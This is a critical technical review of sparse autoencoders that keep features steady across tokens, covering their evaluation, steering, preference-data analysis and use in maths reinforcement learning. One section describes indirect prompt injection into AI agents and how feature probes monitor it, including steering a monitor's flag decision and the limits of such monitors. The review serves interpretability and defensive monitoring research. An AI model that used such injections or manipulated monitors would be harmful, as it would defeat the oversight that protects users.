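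The evaluation also doesn't separate the T-SAE's high-level features from its low-level ones. Four fifths of the dictionary is low-level by design, and the 1,000 sampled features came from the whole dictionary. The overall pass rate of 16.8% could therefore mean that anywhere from none to 84% of the high-level features passed. The retrieval test also used the full code instead of only the steady, high-level part.

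For retrieval, the token-level SAEs set weak activations to zero at each token and then averaged the codes, while the chunk-level SAEs averaged first. Suppose the threshold is 2, the earlier topic feature has values of 3.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 2.8, and a word feature has values of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Averaging after the threshold gives 1.45 for the topic and 1.0 for the word, so the word still affects the comparison. Averaging first gives 2.03 and 1.0, and the threshold then removes the word. Averaging first is part of what makes chunk-level codes useful, but it means that the retrieval gap doesn't come only from better features. Applying a token-level SAE directly to averages would not make the comparison fair, because Der and colleagues found a large error when they did so.

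Wang and colleagues checked how pooling affects reasoning detection. When they averaged token codes over 128-token chunks and set new thresholds, BatchTopK's detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but its rate of correctly rejecting passages with only cue words rose by 24 points. The T-SAE's results changed by at most 5 points. However, they kept the features they had chosen for single tokens, and other features might work better after averaging.

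The control texts are harder on the token-level SAEs by design. The rewritten passages leave out the words on which the BatchTopK and T-SAE features fired, and the passages without reasoning include them. No one did the same with the patterns that activate Mean-Chunk's features. Wang and colleagues defend this design by arguing that users want to find reasoning that lacks the usual words. The 66% is good evidence that Mean-Chunk's feature doesn't need those words, but the gap of more than 60 points overstates the method's general advantage.

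The instructions for describing features may also have favoured chunks. The describing model had to give a topic, style or purpose and could not look for a trigger word, even for token-level features that detect one. These descriptions then served as the target for steering. The steering score uses the best result from several strengths for each feature, so it measures what a user could achieve by searching over strengths rather than using a fixed one.

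Fidelity is the least comparable measure. Since predicting a neighbour is harder than reconstructing an input, Wang and colleagues divide each SAE's FVE by that of a reference for the same task. Mean-Chunk reaches 93.8%, but this is the share of variance between averages, so it doesn't measure the variation among tokens inside a chunk. The normalised score can also rise while an SAE gets worse. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1.5 lowered Joint-Chunk's FVE from 0.926 to 0.897 for its own average and from 0.670 to 0.662 for the neighbour's. The combined score still rose from 0.9355 to 0.9378, because it gave more weight to the task with the easier reference.

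### What one code cannot show

The most important information lost by using one code for a whole span is where in the span each feature occurred. A code for a 500-token answer may contain a feature for refusal without showing whether the refusal came in the first sentence or the last. The code is also available only once the span is complete, and it combines hidden states from before and after any event within it. Someone who wants to know what led the model to refuse can therefore trace the cause to an earlier turn, but not to a specific point in the turn where it refused.

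A feature that appears in only a few tokens can disappear from the span's code. If five tokens out of 500 each contribute 10 along a feature's direction and the rest contribute nothing, the average contains only 0.1, which may well be too little to activate the feature. Shorter spans reduce this dilution, but averaging over them removes less of the variation in wording. If the subject changes within a span, the code includes both subjects without showing that they were separate.

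For SAEs that encode a plain average, some of the position can be recovered. The encoder is linear up to the point where it sets small values to zero, so the value for the average is exactly the average of the values for the tokens:

$$w_j \cdot \bar{x} + b_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} (w_j \cdot x_t + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the encoder weights and bias of feature $j$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. Anyone who has kept the individual hidden states can calculate how much each token contributed to a turn-averaged or chunk-level feature. A large contribution at a full stop wouldn't show that the feature arose there, because the language model may have gathered the information from earlier words. The calculation doesn't work for the step-level SAE, whose code comes from a whole transformer.

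## What the stable features represent

A feature can stay active through a passage without representing what the passage is about. In an exam question on how plants convert sunlight into energy, the topic (plant biology), the style (a formal multiple-choice question) and the intent (testing someone's knowledge) are the same at every token. So is the document identity, which is whatever sets this question apart from all other texts. The T-SAE's contrastive loss rewards features that represent any of these properties, and a Persistent SAE will carry any of them forward if that improves reconstruction. A test can distinguish these properties only if they vary separately across its texts.

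### Probes for subject, question and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the last 20 tokens of MMLU exam questions to predict each token's subject category (such as "Professional Medicine"), the question it came from and its part of speech. Each probe's input was either the raw hidden states or the codes of a T-SAE, a Matryoshka SAE or a BatchTopK SAE.

Most of these probes used only 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, chosen by comparing average activations inside and outside each class. They tested whether a few features are enough to predict the label, which matters for interpreting the features. Another probe used all the features to test whether the code contains the information at all.

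Bhalla and colleagues publish the accuracies as curves without printed values, so the ranking is clearer than the exact scores. For Gemma-2-2B, the vertical scale runs from 0.65 to 0.95 for subject, from 0.4 to 1.0 for question and from 0.5 to 1.0 for part of speech. They report these patterns:

| | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE compared with the other SAEs | Clearly better | Clearly better | Equal or slightly worse |
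| T-SAE, where the information is | Mostly high-level features | Mostly high-level features | Both groups about equally |
| Matryoshka SAE, where the information is | Mostly high-level features | Mostly high-level features | Mostly high-level features |

The only printed numbers are the differences between T-SAE versions given earlier. The SAEs ranked in the same order on Pythia, and on text from Wikipedia and FineFineWeb, a collection of web pages sorted by domain.

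A low score for a five-input probe on raw hidden states wouldn't mean that the information is missing, because the probe uses only five of the 2,304 numbers in Gemma's hidden state and superposition spreads each concept over many of them. The probe on all inputs is a better check, but it has about 16,000 inputs for an SAE and 2,304 for the hidden state, which gives the SAE's probe more freedom to fit the labels. An SAE computes its code from the hidden state alone, so it can't add information about the subject, only make that information easier for a simple classifier to use.

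The second and third rows of the table show that the contrastive loss divides the dictionary in a way that nested reconstruction alone does not. But the division is one-sided, because the high-level group still contains a lot of grammatical information. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably because the T-SAE still learns to reproduce each token's hidden state. Its objective therefore rewards surface detail as well as meaning.

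### Recognising a subject or recognising a question

In the question task, every test token comes from a question whose other tokens were used to train the probe, because a probe can only learn the label "question 17" from tokens of question 17. A high score shows that tokens from the same short stretch of text have similar codes, which is close to what the contrastive loss directly trains for.

Bhalla and colleagues could have held out whole questions in the subject task, but they don't say whether they did. If they split the tokens at random and used 80% for training, about 15 of the 19 other tokens from a typical test token's question would be in the training set. A probe could then score well on "Professional Medicine" by recognising individual medical questions, without using any feature for medicine. This would help the T-SAE more than the other SAEs, because its loss treats other texts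 on the same subject as negatives and so encourages features that identify individual texts.

But a probe with five features can't recognise many separate questions, so such a leak would mainly affect the probe on all features. Training with more distant partners raised five-feature accuracy on question but not on subject. If the subject scores came mainly from recognising questions, both should have risen.

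### Spliced texts

Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts and plotted the most active features token by token. One sequence on Gemma contained a biology question about herbicide, a letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and an algebra question about abelian groups. Another contained Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita.

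The T-SAE's features switched on and off near the boundaries between texts and changed fairly little within each text. A feature described as "Historical literature and academic writing" was active on the *Animal Farm* article, and one described as "Worship and spiritual practices" was active on the Gita. In the sequence with the Gita, the strongest features of a Matryoshka SAE fired on all three texts and fluctuated from token to token.

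Of the other labels in the *Animal Farm* plot, "Math concepts" names a topic, while "Formal language", "Numbers and years" and "Quoted speech and text within quotations" describe the form of a text. Activity in the herbicide question also rose and fell with each answer option, so part of it followed the layout. The joined texts differ in nearly every way, including period, genre and punctuation, so a clean switch at a join doesn't show which difference the feature detects.

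Some features kept firing after their own text had ended, in sections on unrelated subjects. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model may retain the earlier context and that the T-SAE reveals it. This is plausible because the model's attention layers still have access to the earlier text. A trained T-SAE also computes each code from a single hidden state, so whatever keeps the feature active must be in that state. In a Persistent SAE, by contrast, a feature's state takes time to fade even if the hidden state has changed completely.

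The contrastive loss could still produce a lag indirectly. It rewards the encoder for responding similarly to neighbouring tokens, which might make a feature sensitive to faint traces of a topic that a standard SAE would set to zero. The retained context would then be real, but it would look stronger in the plot than it is. A label may also be too narrow. If a feature labelled as historical literature responds to formal prose in general, it should stay active when another formal text follows.

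Running the later text through the model without the earlier text would show what the feature was responding to. If the feature still fired, something in the later text was activating it. If it stopped firing, it had been responding to retained context, and the projection of the hidden state onto the feature's direction would show how much of the earlier subject was left. Bhalla and colleagues report neither measurement.

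### Slow features and the current subject

For a numerical test, Luo and colleagues spliced together equal-length segments from five MMLU subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at each token. They held out whole source documents, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a question from its training set.

The probe received part of the dictionary at a time, starting with the features that had the highest persistence coefficients. The score is again AUC, where 0.5 is chance. These are the results for Gemma:

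| Share of the dictionary | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 82 | 164 | 819 | 1,638 | 16,384 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK SAE, random order | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The 82 slowest features identify the subject as well as the whole BatchTopK dictionary does. Luo and colleagues also ranked the features using the subject labels, which worked only slightly better than ranking by persistence. A feature's score for a subject was its average state on tokens of that subject minus its average state on all other tokens, and they took the highest-scoring features for each subject in turn.

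The ranking that Luo and colleagues call an oracle isn't an upper limit. A feature that averages 5 on biology and 4 elsewhere scores 1, while a feature that averages 0.5 on biology and is inactive elsewhere scores only 0.5, even though it identifies biology far more cleanly. The ranking also doesn't avoid redundant features. A better selection method might leave a larger gap.

The random order is also an easy baseline to beat. A BatchTopK SAE has about 20 active features per token, so a random 1% of its dictionary contains 0.2 of them on average, and the probe's input is all zeros on about four tokens out of five. The states of slow features are rarely all zeros, because they carry earlier activations forward. Ranking the BatchTopK features by how often they fire would be a stronger comparison.

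This problem affects the T-SAE too. Even when its high-level features were added first, they gave the probe much less information about the subject than the same number of slow features did. But the T-SAE doesn't rank the features within its high-level group, so Luo and colleagues added them in random order. The first 164 are about 5% of the group and include at most one active feature per token on average. The comparison is fairer at 20% of the dictionary, where the probe has access to the whole high-level group.

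Luo and colleagues also compared tokens within a sequence of four sentences on different subjects. They subtracted the average code and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens. Similarity was higher within a subject than across subjects, by 0.57 for the slow features' states and by 0.14 for the T-SAE's high-level codes.

That result depends on averaging. Before averaging, the slow features' activations had a gap of only 0.03, smaller than the T-SAE's. A fair comparison would average the T-SAE's codes too. A running average also makes nearby tokens similar regardless of the text, and in this sequence all the tokens on the same subject were adjacent. If the sequence had returned to biology at the end, the similarity between the two biology sentences would have shown whether the states depend on the subject or only on the position.

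### A new document on the same subject

Luo and colleagues' best evidence that the stable features represent topic rather than document identity comes from another experiment on the Persistent SAE. They took a 256-token segment of MMLU questions and appended a new document, either on the same subject or on a different one. A feature that identifies one document should carry over equally poorly to both, while a topic feature should be more active when the subject stays the same.

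For each feature, they used separate text from the Pile to find eight partners that often activate within 16 tokens of it. The examples they show form recognisable groups, such as sports, clinical studies and family. On Gemma, the partners of a feature from the first segment were more active in the new document when that document continued the subject than when it did not, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Randomly chosen features with similar firing rates and persistence coefficients showed no such difference.

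The original feature also responded to the continued subject, but less strongly than its partners. Information about the subject therefore seems to be spread over groups of related features, and a single feature may be more specific to one document than its label suggests. The experiment covers features of all speeds, so it doesn't show that slow features generalise best.

### Activity at punctuation and nouns

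Luo and colleagues found that slower features were overrepresented at punctuation and conjunctions, and faster features at nouns, although slow features might be expected to fire mostly on topical words if they represent topics. They sorted the features into five equal groups by persistence coefficient. For each group, they took the share of its activations (before averaging) that fell on a given category of token, and divided it by that category's share of the text. If nouns make up 20% of the text but 30% of the tokens where a group fires, the ratio is 1.5.

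Luo and colleagues connect this with findings that language models gather context at such tokens. The sparsity limit might also contribute, because a noun may need several features to describe the word itself, while a comma needs few, which leaves room under the limit to update the topic. The feature's memory can then carry the topic across the nouns that follow.

But some slow features may just detect punctuation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on every comma, commas occur every ten tokens, and the persistence coefficient is 0.9. The feature's state then stays between 0.6 and 1.5. It measures how common commas are, which could help a probe distinguish history from abstract algebra without any information about either subject. Luo and colleagues list slow features with topical descriptions, such as weather or cosmology, but they chose these as examples.

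The result also concerns the slowest fifth of the dictionary, a much larger group than the 1% they call slow elsewhere. On Pythia, most features in that fifth lose more than half their state by the next token.

### Automated interpretability scores

An automated interpretability score measures how well a written description predicts a feature's activity. One language model writes the description from texts that activate the feature, and a judge then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. Bhalla and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B for both steps and call the results highly noisy. Luo and colleagues, whose results are in the columns marked "retrained", used GPT-4o-mini and a different procedure, so only scores within a column are comparable.

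| | Pythia, original | Gemma, original | Pythia, retrained | Gemma, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| T-SAE, all features | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| T-SAE, high-level | – | – | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| T-SAE, low-level | – | – | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Persistent SAE, all features | – | – | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Persistent SAE, slow | – | – | 0.84 | 0.79 |
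| Persistent SAE, fast | – | – | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| TFA, novel code | – | – | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The T-SAE scores the same as its baselines or slightly lower. In the original experiments, scores varied by about 0.16 from feature to feature, so a gap of 0.02 means little. The Persistent SAE's slow features score clearly lower than its fast ones, by 0.09 on Pythia and 0.10 on Gemma.

Luo and colleagues attribute this gap to testing single activations of features that build up over a passage. They scored the activation before averaging, not the state. If a feature fires on four commas in a passage about cosmology, the description "cosmology" is right about the passage, but a judge who uses it to predict single activations will pick words like "galaxy" and miss all four commas. The state, which stays above zero between the commas, would fit the description much better. A fast feature for the word "In"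 at the start of a sentence doesn't have this problem, because its description specifies exactly where it fires.

This explanation is reasonable but untested. Slow features might also score lower because they respond to a less coherent set of texts. Asking the judge to predict the average state over a whole passage would help distinguish between the two explanations. The first applies less to the original T-SAE scores, because the judge in that evaluation sorted whole examples by whether they activate the feature.

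The scores may not fall steadily with persistence either. If the score for all features is a plain average, the 49% of features between slow and fast must score about 0.79 on Pythia, below the slow features, and 0.81 on Gemma. These estimates could be off by several hundredths, because the group scores don't always average to the score for the whole dictionary. For example, the T-SAE's groups on Pythia average 0.89 when weighted by size, but the printed score for all features is 0.87.

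A high score also doesn't mean that a feature is meaningful, because the test measures how accurate the feature's description is. A fast Gemma feature described as the substring "mk" in mathematical text, for example, scored 0.93.

### What t-SNE plots can show

Both teams also support their claims with t-SNE plots, which place high-dimensional points on a flat map so that near neighbours stay close together. The sizes of clusters and the distances between them mean little, and the plot can change with the settings.

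Document identity is especially easy to mistake for topic in this kind of plot. Luo and colleagues plotted the last 20 tokens of 100 sequences from five subjects, or 2,000 points. If a code contained only the identity of each sequence, the map would show 100 small islands of 20 points. Each island would have a single colour when coloured by subject, so the map would look orderly even though the code had no information about subjects. Islands of the same colour would have to lie together consistently to be evidence that the code represents topic. Averaging makes the islands tighter because neighbouring tokens then have nearly the same state.

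A plot can also fail to show information that the features contain. In Bhalla and colleagues' plots, the T-SAE's high-level features cluster by subject and question, and its low-level features cluster by part of speech. Yet their probes recovered part-of-speech information about equally well from both groups. In the high-level group, part of speech contributed too little to the distances between points to affect the clusters.

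The two teams' maps also differ for the T-SAE. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues show its high-level features clustering strongly by subject, while Luo and colleagues, who followed the same 20-token setup, show only limited separation. Judging by their smoothness scores, Luo and colleagues may have swapped the labels for the two groups on Pythia, which could explain the difference there. On Gemma, their smoothness scores matched the original, so a swap would not explain why their map shows the T-SAE separating European history but mixing the other four subjects.

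The evidence about what a T-SAE represents is even weaker for a larger model. Bhalla and colleagues trained a T-SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a fifth of the usual number of steps and report only that its t-SNE map looks similar.

### Topic, style and intent

The tests separate topic from document identity fairly well when they use new documents, but they are much worse at separating topic from style or intent. The table shows how a feature for each property would perform.

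| The feature represents | Question probe | Subject probe with whole documents held out | New document on the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Useful | Useful | More active |
| Identity of one text | Useful | Not useful | No difference |
| Style or intent | Useful if questions differ in it | Useful if subjects differ in it | More active if subjects differ in it |

MMLU subjects differ in style. Abstract algebra questions are full of symbols, and European history questions usually quote a long passage from a historical source. The one subject that the retrained T-SAE separated on Gemma is therefore one that a feature could detect from its format.

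Individual descriptions mix these properties too. Luo and colleagues list a slow Gemma feature that responds to "expressions of self-acceptance and emotional support in personal growth narratives", which combines a subject, a tone and a genre. To find out which matters, someone could write about the same subjects in exam questions, letters and encyclopedia articles, train a probe on two of these styles and test it on the third.

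Testing whether the stable features represent intent requires a different experiment, in which the subject and style stay fixed and only the purpose changes. For example, a question about a household poison could come from a worried parent or from someone planning to poison someone. MMLU can't provide such pairs because all its questions have the same purpose.

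## Uses in dataset analysis, steering and monitoring

A feature can be useful before anyone has settled whether it represents a topic, a style or an intent. Someone exploring a dataset only needs it to point to something worth checking. Researchers have tried using features that stay steady across tokens to analyse human preferences, steer a model's output, detect attacks on AI agents and study how training changes a model. The value of the features in each case depends partly on whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

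### Human preference data

Bhalla and colleagues used the T-SAE to analyse HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. Each entry has two answers to the same prompt, one that a human rater chose and one that the rater rejected. They took 1,000 samples from the harmlessness part and averaged each feature's activation over each sequence. They then subtracted the average for the chosen answer from the average for the rejected one. These are eight of the 15 features with the largest differences:

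| Feature description | Rejected minus chosen |
|---|---|
| Varied text concepts | 0.167 |
| Etiquette and social behavior guidelines | 0.099 |
| Transition words and phrases | 0.063 |
| Crime and malicious activities | 0.060 |
| Legal and formal language | 0.058 |
| Quotes and speech | 0.052 |
| The word "the" | 0.047 |
| Violent or aggressive behavior descriptions | 0.044 |

One would expect raters to reject crime and violence, but not transition words and formal language. Bhalla and colleagues read the answers and found that raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and an unhelpful one, and preferred the unhelpful one. The unhelpful answer was often a single irrelevant sentence, while the harmful one was longer and contained quotations and references. In one example, the user asks how a Ponzi scheme works. The rejected answer explains it at length, and the chosen one only offers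 to talk about it.

Rejected answers averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰). Bhalla and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a simple length count, so that count alone would have found it. Sorting the pairs by difference in length would probably also have led them to similar examples. The T-SAE gave them the idea of counting length, but length is one of the first things an analyst might check anyway, so a pattern that nobody would think to look for would be a better demonstration.

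The difference is also modest for individual pairs. If the test compared 1,000 answers of each kind, the p-value implies that answer lengths have a standard deviation of about 42 tokens. If lengths are also normally distributed, the rejected answer would be longer in only about 58% of pairs.

Averaging over a sequence keeps a longer answer from scoring higher just because of its length. But a one-sentence answer has little room for transitions or quotations, so features that track them can still depend on length. Bhalla and colleagues found that the features they suspected of depending on length correlated more strongly with the length difference than the safety-related features did. The safety features may depend on length too, since a one-line evasion has little room to describe a crime. Repeating the analysis on pairs of similar length would show which differences remain.

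Bhalla and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE as their baseline, and its most prominent features included "specific bicycle components" and "terms related to data management". Ranking by average activation favours steady features, so this comparison may overstate the T-SAE's advantage. Suppose a 40-token answer describes a crime. A feature with an activation of 4 on every token averages 4, while a feature with an activation of 8 on only two crime-related words averages 0.4. The second feature could identify such answers just as reliably and still rank much lower. Counting the answers in which each feature fires would be a fairer comparison. Bhalla and colleagues also didn't try comparing word frequencies or asking a language model to describe how the chosen and rejected answers differ.

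### Steering Gemma-2-2B

For steering, Bhalla and colleagues encoded the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, increased the activation of one feature, decoded the result and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. If the increase is $\delta$ and the feature's decoder direction is $w_j$, everything else cancels:

$$x'_t = x_t + \delta\, w_j$$

Steering adds the same vector to the model's activations at every token. The encoder doesn't affect this vector, so a feature's consistency across tokens can affect steering only through the decoder direction learned in training.

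This suggests why steering might work better with a feature that is active over a whole passage. In the photosynthesis example, adding 10 units of the topic direction $p$ moves the hidden state only towards plant biology. Adding 10 units of the blended feature $a$ adds 9.5 units of $p$ and 3.2 units of $u$, the direction for the word "plants". The hidden state of "plants" has only 1 unit of $u$, so the steering makes every token look strongly like that word, and the model may start repeating it. A feature that has to be active on nouns, verbs and commas is less likely to have a large component along any one word's direction.

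To test this, Bhalla and colleagues chose about 30 concepts and looked for a corresponding feature in each of three SAEs: the T-SAE, their own Matryoshka SAE, and a public Matryoshka SAE from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. They tried nine steering strengths from 10 to 15,000. Llama-3.3-70B graded each output from 0 to 3 on both coherence and how strongly it contained the concept, and the team checked the grading by hand.

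The T-SAE had the best trade-off between the two grades. In the published examples, its medical feature produced case reports at all three strengths. The Matryoshka SAE's medical feature produced a text about electrons in a magnetic field at the lowest strength and a string of repeated digits at the highest.

#### Whether high-level features explain the gain

Bhalla and colleagues credit this result to high-level features. But seven of the 29 T-SAE features they list are numbered above 3,276, where the high-level group ends. Three of these are the features for psychological concepts, vaccines and metastasis discussed earlier. The other four are "breastfeeding and milk" (4421), "hope and related words" (6988), "smells and scents" (8147) and "the concept of life" (12301).

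These numbers probably follow the order of the dictionary, since 22 of the 29 features in the list fall in the first fifth, and only about six would if the features were chosen at random. About a quarter of the steering features therefore seem to be low-level ones, to which the contrastive loss doesn't apply.

The Matryoshka SAE has the same 20:80 division, and 14 of its 29 features are outside the first fifth. The matched pairs divide as follows:

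| | Matryoshka feature in the first 20% | Matryoshka feature outside it |
|---|---|---|
| T-SAE feature in the first 20% | 14 pairs | 8 pairs |
| T-SAE feature outside it | 1 pair | 6 pairs |

The comparison thus mixes two differences. The T-SAE has a contrastive loss, and more of its features come from the inner group, which nested training pushes towards general concepts even without that loss. Bhalla and colleagues report only the average over all features, but their existing outputs would be enough to separate the two effects. If consistency causes the gain, the T-SAE should do clearly better in the 14 pairs where both features are high-level, and have little or no advantage in the six where both are low-level.

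#### Descriptions and simpler baselines

The grading also used a different description of the concept for each SAE. For lighting, the T-SAE's output had to contain "lighting concepts", while the public SAE's had to contain "references to light behavior and interaction in optical measurements". A paragraph about bedside lamps would satisfy only the first description. For Colorado, the public SAE's closest match was a feature for Ohio. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the public SAE's more specific descriptions may have lowered its success score.

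The bias is less clear between the paper's own two SAEs, because the T-SAE sometimes has the narrower description. For example, its feature for "smells and scents" is paired with the other SAE's feature for "sensory input and perception". Grading every output for a concept against the same description would remove the bias.

The claim that the T-SAE works over a wider range of steering strengths depends on how strength is scaled. The same increase in a feature's activation changes the hidden state more if the feature's decoder vector is longer. Measuring strength as the size of that change relative to the hidden state's norm would make the ranges comparable.

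Bhalla and colleagues compared steering with the T-SAE only to steering with other SAEs. They did not test asking for the concept in the prompt, or adding the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without it. They cite *AxBench*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Arora and colleagues in which simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering, so it remains open whether the T-SAE closes that gap. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an SAE trained on the averages of text chunks had the highest steering score, ahead of their version of the T-SAE.

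### Monitoring for prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may not act on it until much later. Luo and colleagues tested whether a Persistent SAE, which gives each feature a decaying memory, could still reveal the injection at that point.

One monitoring experiment used recorded runs of a Llama-3.3-70B agent on simulated banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B read each run as an external monitor, and the SAEs encoded Gemma's hidden states.

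Luo and colleagues trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text to distinguish runs with an injection from runs without one, then applied it without retraining at points up to 350 tokens later. The Persistent SAE's fast features and the standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the end of the untrusted text. Their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow features retained a clearer signal.

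The state a feature carries over from earlier tokens can hardly explain a signal that lasts this long. Even the slowest Gemma feature that Luo and colleagues list would retain only about a ten-trillionth of its state after 350 tokens, and retaining half would require a coefficient of 0.998. Unless the dictionary contains much slower features than those listed, the encoder must have reactivated the slow features after the injection. Luo and colleagues also suggest that this reactivation contributes, because the monitor's hidden states may still carry the earlier context.

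#### Other explanations for the signal

The renewed activations might reflect a change of subject, for example from booking a hotel to transferring money, rather than the injection itself. Slow features are good at tracking the subject, and the comparison runs do not rule this out because they had no injected content. A control with harmless off-topic text in the same place would show whether the probe detects attacks or any change of subject.

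Luo and colleagues kept only failed attacks, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising an obviously malicious action. This is a sensible precaution, but an agent that notices an injection may comment on it afterwards, which would add new evidence to the later text. The results also don't cover successful attacks, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

#### Simpler monitors

The slow features kept their signal better than the raw hidden state, which was one of the baselines. But the test required a probe trained at one position to work at others. A probe trained on hidden states from several distances might do as well without an SAE.

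Luo and colleagues also don't report how well a running average of a standard SAE's features performs on this task, although such an average identified a passage's subject better than the Persistent SAE did when all features were available.

The simplest option is to store the probe's highest score so far. If the probe detects the injection best at the end of the untrusted text, a monitor that reads the whole run then doesn't need to detect it again 350 tokens later. Checking many positions would cause more false alarms, so the threshold would have to be stricter. Slow features would be more useful to a monitor that checks only a few points in a run.

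#### Changing the monitor's answer

A second experiment tested whether the features that the probe relied on affect the monitor's own judgement. Luo and colleagues cut each run off at a chosen distance after the untrusted text and added a question asking whether to flag the run. For each representation, they took the 128 features with the largest probe weights $\beta_j$ and combined them into one direction:

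$$v = \sum_j \beta_j\, w_j$$

They scaled this direction to 10% of the hidden state's length, then added it to the hidden state at the last token of the question in one version and subtracted it in the other. In each version, they measured the monitor's raw score (logit) for "yes" minus its logit for "no". The reported effect is half the gap between the two results. If adding the direction gives a difference of 1.0 and subtracting it gives 0.2, the effect is 0.4.

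The slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance. Directions from the baseline SAEs had small or negative effects. These results are better evidence than the probe alone that the slow features' directions affect the monitor.

However, the intervention changes a single token and uses only decoder directions, so it doesn't use the Persistent SAE's memory. The limit of 128 features per group keeps 78% of the 164 slow features but under 2% of the 8,192 fast ones, so the direction for the fast features may leave out much of what their probe had learned. Luo and colleagues don't report comparisons with a random direction of the same length or with a direction from a probe on the raw hidden states, so it isn't clear how much of the effect is specific to slow features.

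A positive effect also doesn't mean that the monitor's answer became more accurate, or even that it changed from "no" to "yes". The agent's runs were already recorded, so the experiment could not affect what the agent did, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown no effect on its actions.

### Reinforcement learning on maths problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses T-SAE features to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts each problem several times and an automatic checker scores each attempt 1 or 0. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The study mainly uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and classifies problems as easy if the model solves them in all eight attempts, hard if it solves them in none, and medium otherwise.

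The study trained a T-SAE with 24,576 features on a model that had finished training on all the problems, then applied it unchanged to models trained on only easy, medium or hard problems. This allows all the models to be compared using the same features, but the T-SAE may lack features that exist only in one of the other models.

To find features related to reasoning, the study gave each feature $i$ a score:

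$$\frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's average activation on a preset list of reasoning words, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average on other tokens. $H_i$ is close to 1 if the feature responds evenly to different groups of reasoning words, and $\alpha$ sets how much this evenness counts.

Thirty-five features scored higher only after training on hard problems, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. Some of the 35 promote words such as "implies" and "assume", which the study links to advanced proofs. It describes most of the features without a clear meaning as probable statistical artifacts.

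Hard problems also strengthened features for "Therefore" and "is", which the study interprets as filler. A score based on a word list can't easily distinguish a real deduction from text that only sounds like one. This matters especially for T-SAEs, because the reasoning features in Wang and colleagues' version depended heavily on cue words.

#### Comparison with a standard SAE

The study makes only one comparison with a standard SAE. It sorts features by the kind of token on which each activates most strongly and counts the features that peak on the 200 most common of these tokens.

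| Token category | Standard SAE features | T-SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keywords | 2,837 | 2,875 |
| Digits | 4,044 | 3,447 |
| Structural tokens | 217 | 989 |
| Punctuation and whitespace | 1,987 | 1,178 |

The numbers for reasoning keywords are almost the same, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer the T-SAE for studying reasoning. It also does not measure how steady the features are. The analysis of easy, medium and hard problems did not include the standard SAE, so there is no evidence that the contrastive loss contributed to the findings.

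#### Training with the features

The study also used the features to guide training. It gave each token a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on how far the reasoning features in its own and later sentences had moved away from those of a reference model. When all attempts at a problem got the same score, which normally provides no useful signal, it ranked the attempts by how active their reasoning features were. The study acknowledges that if all the attempts were wrong, this ranking could reward the one that sounded most like reasoning.

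These are the average scores on five maths benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.91 |
| Hard problems | 31.88 |
| All problems | 36.67 or 37.63 |
| Hard problems, rewritten to be solved backwards | 36.86 |
| Medium problems | 38.08 |
| Feature-guided training | 38.40 |

The study reports two different results for training on all problems. It also reports two for training on hard problems alone, 30.91 in its main comparison and 31.88 in its more detailed results. The row with 30.91 repeats the original model's scores on every benchmark, so the comparison here uses 31.88. By that figure, feature-guided training outperformed training on hard problems alone by about 6.5 points, not the 7.5 that the main comparison implies.

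Choosing medium problems is much simpler than feature-guided training and comes within 0.32 points of it. One of the study's two definitions of "medium" also includes problems that the model always solves. The AIME 2024 benchmark has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The study reports no repeated runs for this comparison and doesn't test the same training method with features from a standard SAE, randomly chosen features, or counts of the reasoning words.
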